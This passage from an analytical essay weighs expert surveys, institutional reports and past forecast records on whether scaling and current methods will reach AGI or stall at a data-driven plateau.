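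The existing evidence doesn't settle the matter. The failures Kirgis and colleagues observed mean that Davidson's first stage was not complete in mid-2026. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed says that inventing new paradigms is probably what an automated researcher would be worst at. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments, says in the same article that a shortage of human experts already limits the work. Davidson replies, in effect, that AI companies are spending billions on the problem and "the market economy will find a way".

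Davidson's case would weaken if automated researchers became good at improving benchmark scores but the amount of data needed to learn a new job hardly fell, or if learning methods that worked across many digital tasks kept failing outside them. Reed says he has looked for evidence that RL carries over widely to tasks a model never practised, and has not found it. The mixed results from training on one subject and testing on another don't yet provide it. An AI that learned a badly documented job in a few weeks, from about as much experience as a new employee gets, would weaken Reed's case even more than that evidence would.

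## What experts and forecasters expect

Reed and Davidson know much the same evidence but expect different things, as do many people who follow AI closely. Survey results on such opinions are easy to misread, because a researcher who doubts one route to general intelligence may be confident that another will work, and most surveys cover only one of the two.

### Doubts about scaling alone

The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI 2025). In it, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The report's panel took this as doubt about whether today's machine-learning methods are sufficient. Respondents were not asked whether AI would stop short of general intelligence whatever methods were used. In the chapter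 on robots and other embodied AI, the panel wrote that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance or beyond.

The phrase "current AI approaches" was also ambiguous. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first reasoning models came out. Anyone who considered reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers a new approach could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within a few years. Marcus and Sutskever also reject scaling alone without predicting that AI will stop advancing.

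Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76 per cent figure is based on answers from between 150 and 260 people.

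Many of the respondents also seem to have expected a different design to succeed. About 62 per cent thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath makes this requirement look too strict for mathematics, unless the calculators and programs a model uses count as part of the system. The respondents also seem to have taken the possibility of AGI seriously, since 82 per cent wanted any AGI developed by private companies to be under public control, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

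Press coverage overstated the finding. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models. It also cited as a sign of trouble that OpenAI had not yet released its rumoured GPT-5, which the company went on to release in August 2025.

In the same article, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the report, gives a reason to expect a ceiling on one design. He says that current methods train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes through once from input to output. He argues that such circuits represent many concepts badly, almost as a giant lookup table, so they need vast amounts of data and still leave gaps. As evidence, he says that ordinary players can easily beat "superhuman" Go programs. His argument applies less well to a model that writes out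 long reasoning, because each token it writes becomes input for another pass through the circuit. But the argument could still explain why models need so much more data than people do.

A small survey from October 2026 separated the two questions that the AAAI figure combines. The technology news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian news site Playtech, reports that 52 per cent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 26 per cent thought current methods might be enough, and 19 per cent thought they were enough. Only 4 per cent thought AGI was unachievable. Two-thirds believed that it already existed or would arrive within five years, so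 at least 19 of the 103 must have thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it would exist by 2031. The sample is too small to give reliable percentages for the whole field, but it shows that someone's doubts about current methods are a poor guide to their view of the fourth claim.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also consults "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run between 20 April and 11 May 2026, that asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at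 least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its running cost must be no more than five times the cost of a person.

The median expert put the probability at 80 per cent. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Combined, these answers give an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80 per cent, and their median date was 2047.

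The remaining 20 per cent is roughly the most weight the median expert could give to the strong glass ceiling hypothesis, because it also covers very slow progress, a ban, a world war, AI that costs six times as much as a person, and a panel that cannot agree. The bar is also so high that AI could still fail this test long after passing the median-human standard, which would make the third claim false. The median expert considers a long delay more likely, since the same answers imply a 60 per cent chance that no such system exists by 2050.

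AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence". Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone chooses to use them. The group ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses.

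The table shows the year by which the researchers thought there was a 50 per cent chance of reaching each milestone. For 2016, the middle column shows 2061.

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two columns are 56 years apart in the latest survey, though they should be almost the same, since a machine that can do every task can do the tasks that make up any job. The definitions differ a little, and each participant saw only some of the questions, but a change of wording evidently shifts the answers by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this effect among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that people who choose to work on AI are unusually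 optimistic about it. The trend within each column is more informative than any one date, because the questions stayed mostly the same between surveys.

The way a survey question is designed can also hide some respondents' belief that AI progress will stall. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to divide its probability among "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030. A critic objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. If so, no scenario matched the view of panelists who expected a plateau.

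Survey results also depend on who answers. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. People at these companies tend to expect more of AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier laboratories. The laboratory staff know about results that outsiders have not seen, but they have also chosen to work for companies betting on rapid progress.

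### What institutions conclude

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind think developers may overcome a shortage of good data "relatively smoothly" by training systems on their own experience in simulations and the real world. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, larger investments and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down). If nothing slows this growth, effective compute would increase a thousandfold by the end of the decade. But Genewein and colleagues, whose company is spending heavily on the current paradigm, add that progress under it "may equally" reach its natural limits by then. They give no probabilities.

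They also estimate that if frontier abilities stopped improving, better chips and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. AI's effect on the economy would therefore keep growing during a plateau in the best systems, and someone who watched only how widely AI was used could easily fail to notice the plateau.

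Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. But the panel thinks scaling is "running into data and compute constraints", so the frontier is shifting toward reasoning and using more compute when models answer.

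Press coverage again stated the claim more strongly than the experts did. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the study's panel considers new, high-quality data scarce and frontier compute too expensive, but expects the next phase of AI progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. The panel also says that few people predicted the present state of AI even five years ago, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace holds.

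The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews similar questions for governments. Genewein and colleagues cite its 2025 finding that performance on many benchmarks had recently accelerated, though this is not a forecast. According to the foreword to an earlier edition, published by the UK government, experts disagreed about AI's capabilities, especially its future ones.

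### Prominent voices and their interests

Yann LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up" large language models would not lead to human-level AI. Landymore writes in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that LeCun believes the path to advanced AI lies in a different design, "world models", which learn from physical data as well as language.

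Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said AGI "could come as early as 2026". This forecast is hard to score because "could" and "as early as" commit him only to a possibility.

Bengio told The Guardian that there is a "clear possibility" of hitting a wall, meaning an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly. But he called a stall "a minority scenario" and thought continued progress more likely. Such a difficulty might have nothing to do with data, so measuring how much text exists would not reveal it. His description also allows for the difficulty to be solved slowly, in which case the stall would be temporary.

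All these people have something to gain if others believe them. Fortune notes that predictions of AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on chips and energy. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital has written that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments companies are proposing for the next decade. On the other side, LeCun benefits if money moves from language models to world models. University researchers cannot afford to build the largest systems, as the AAAI panel noted, and their work becomes more important if scale is not enough.

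However, interests don't explain everything. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned in September 2026 and warned that both companies were racing toward superintelligence. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is "not a marketing stunt". If he is right about his former colleagues, they expect rapid progress in private as well as in public, though they could still be wrong.

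### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, the experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

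The 2026 panel made a similar mistake, which became clear within weeks. The institute asked how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of the year, measured at 80 per cent success instead of the usual 50. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

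The panel's longer forecast looks cautious too. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours at 80 per cent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. If the 80 per cent measure doubled every 196 days, METR's slower, long-run rate for the 50 per cent measure, it would reach eight hours around August 2027. The experts were in effect predicting a marked slowdown.

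Mathematics may provide another example. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. One of these famous unsolved problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Genewein and colleagues already cite a 2026 OpenAI proof about a version of that problem, though this does not settle whether the forecast has come true.

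AI Impacts' respondents moved their date for machines that can do every task by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then brought it forward by 17 years in little more than two years. They were evidently surprised. The next survey will not necessarily bring the date forward again, because forecasters who expected that should already have changed their answers. Still, a run of surprises in one direction is a reason to suspect, though not proof, that a forecast remains too cautious.

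Forecasts have also been too optimistic. The AAAI panel recalls that AI went through several "winters", periods of lost confidence and funding, after researchers had promised too much. Hinton's prediction about radiologists is a more recent example. The examples of overly cautious forecasts come mostly from mathematics and programming, where RL works best, so they don't show that forecasters have underestimated progress at running an office or learning a new trade. The institute also presented the Olympiad result as especially surprising, so it is not a fair sample of the tournament's questions.

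### Why agreement counts for little here

Agreement among experts is good evidence when they reach their opinions separately. Suppose 101 experts each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same argument, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single expert.

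AI experts' judgments are far from independent. They read the same scaling papers, watch the same benchmarks and cite the same estimate of how much text exists. Some of the assessments also share contributors. Michael Wooldridge sat on the AAAI panel and chaired the AI100 panel. Peter Norvig and Yoshua Bengio both contributed to the AAAI chapter on AGI; Norvig was also on the AI100 panel, and Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report. The three reports therefore shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations that scaling alone is insufficient.

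Experts disagree more than their median forecasts suggest. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. A single median year doesn't show that some people expect AGI within a few years and others don't expect it this century.

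Experts have not been able to check their predictions about a data wall against results, because no frontier developer is known to have used up the useful public text and then tried to keep improving a model by other means. They are extrapolating from small experiments and from a period when text was still plentiful. Their opinions will deserve more weight once a developer has run out of text and they have seen the results.
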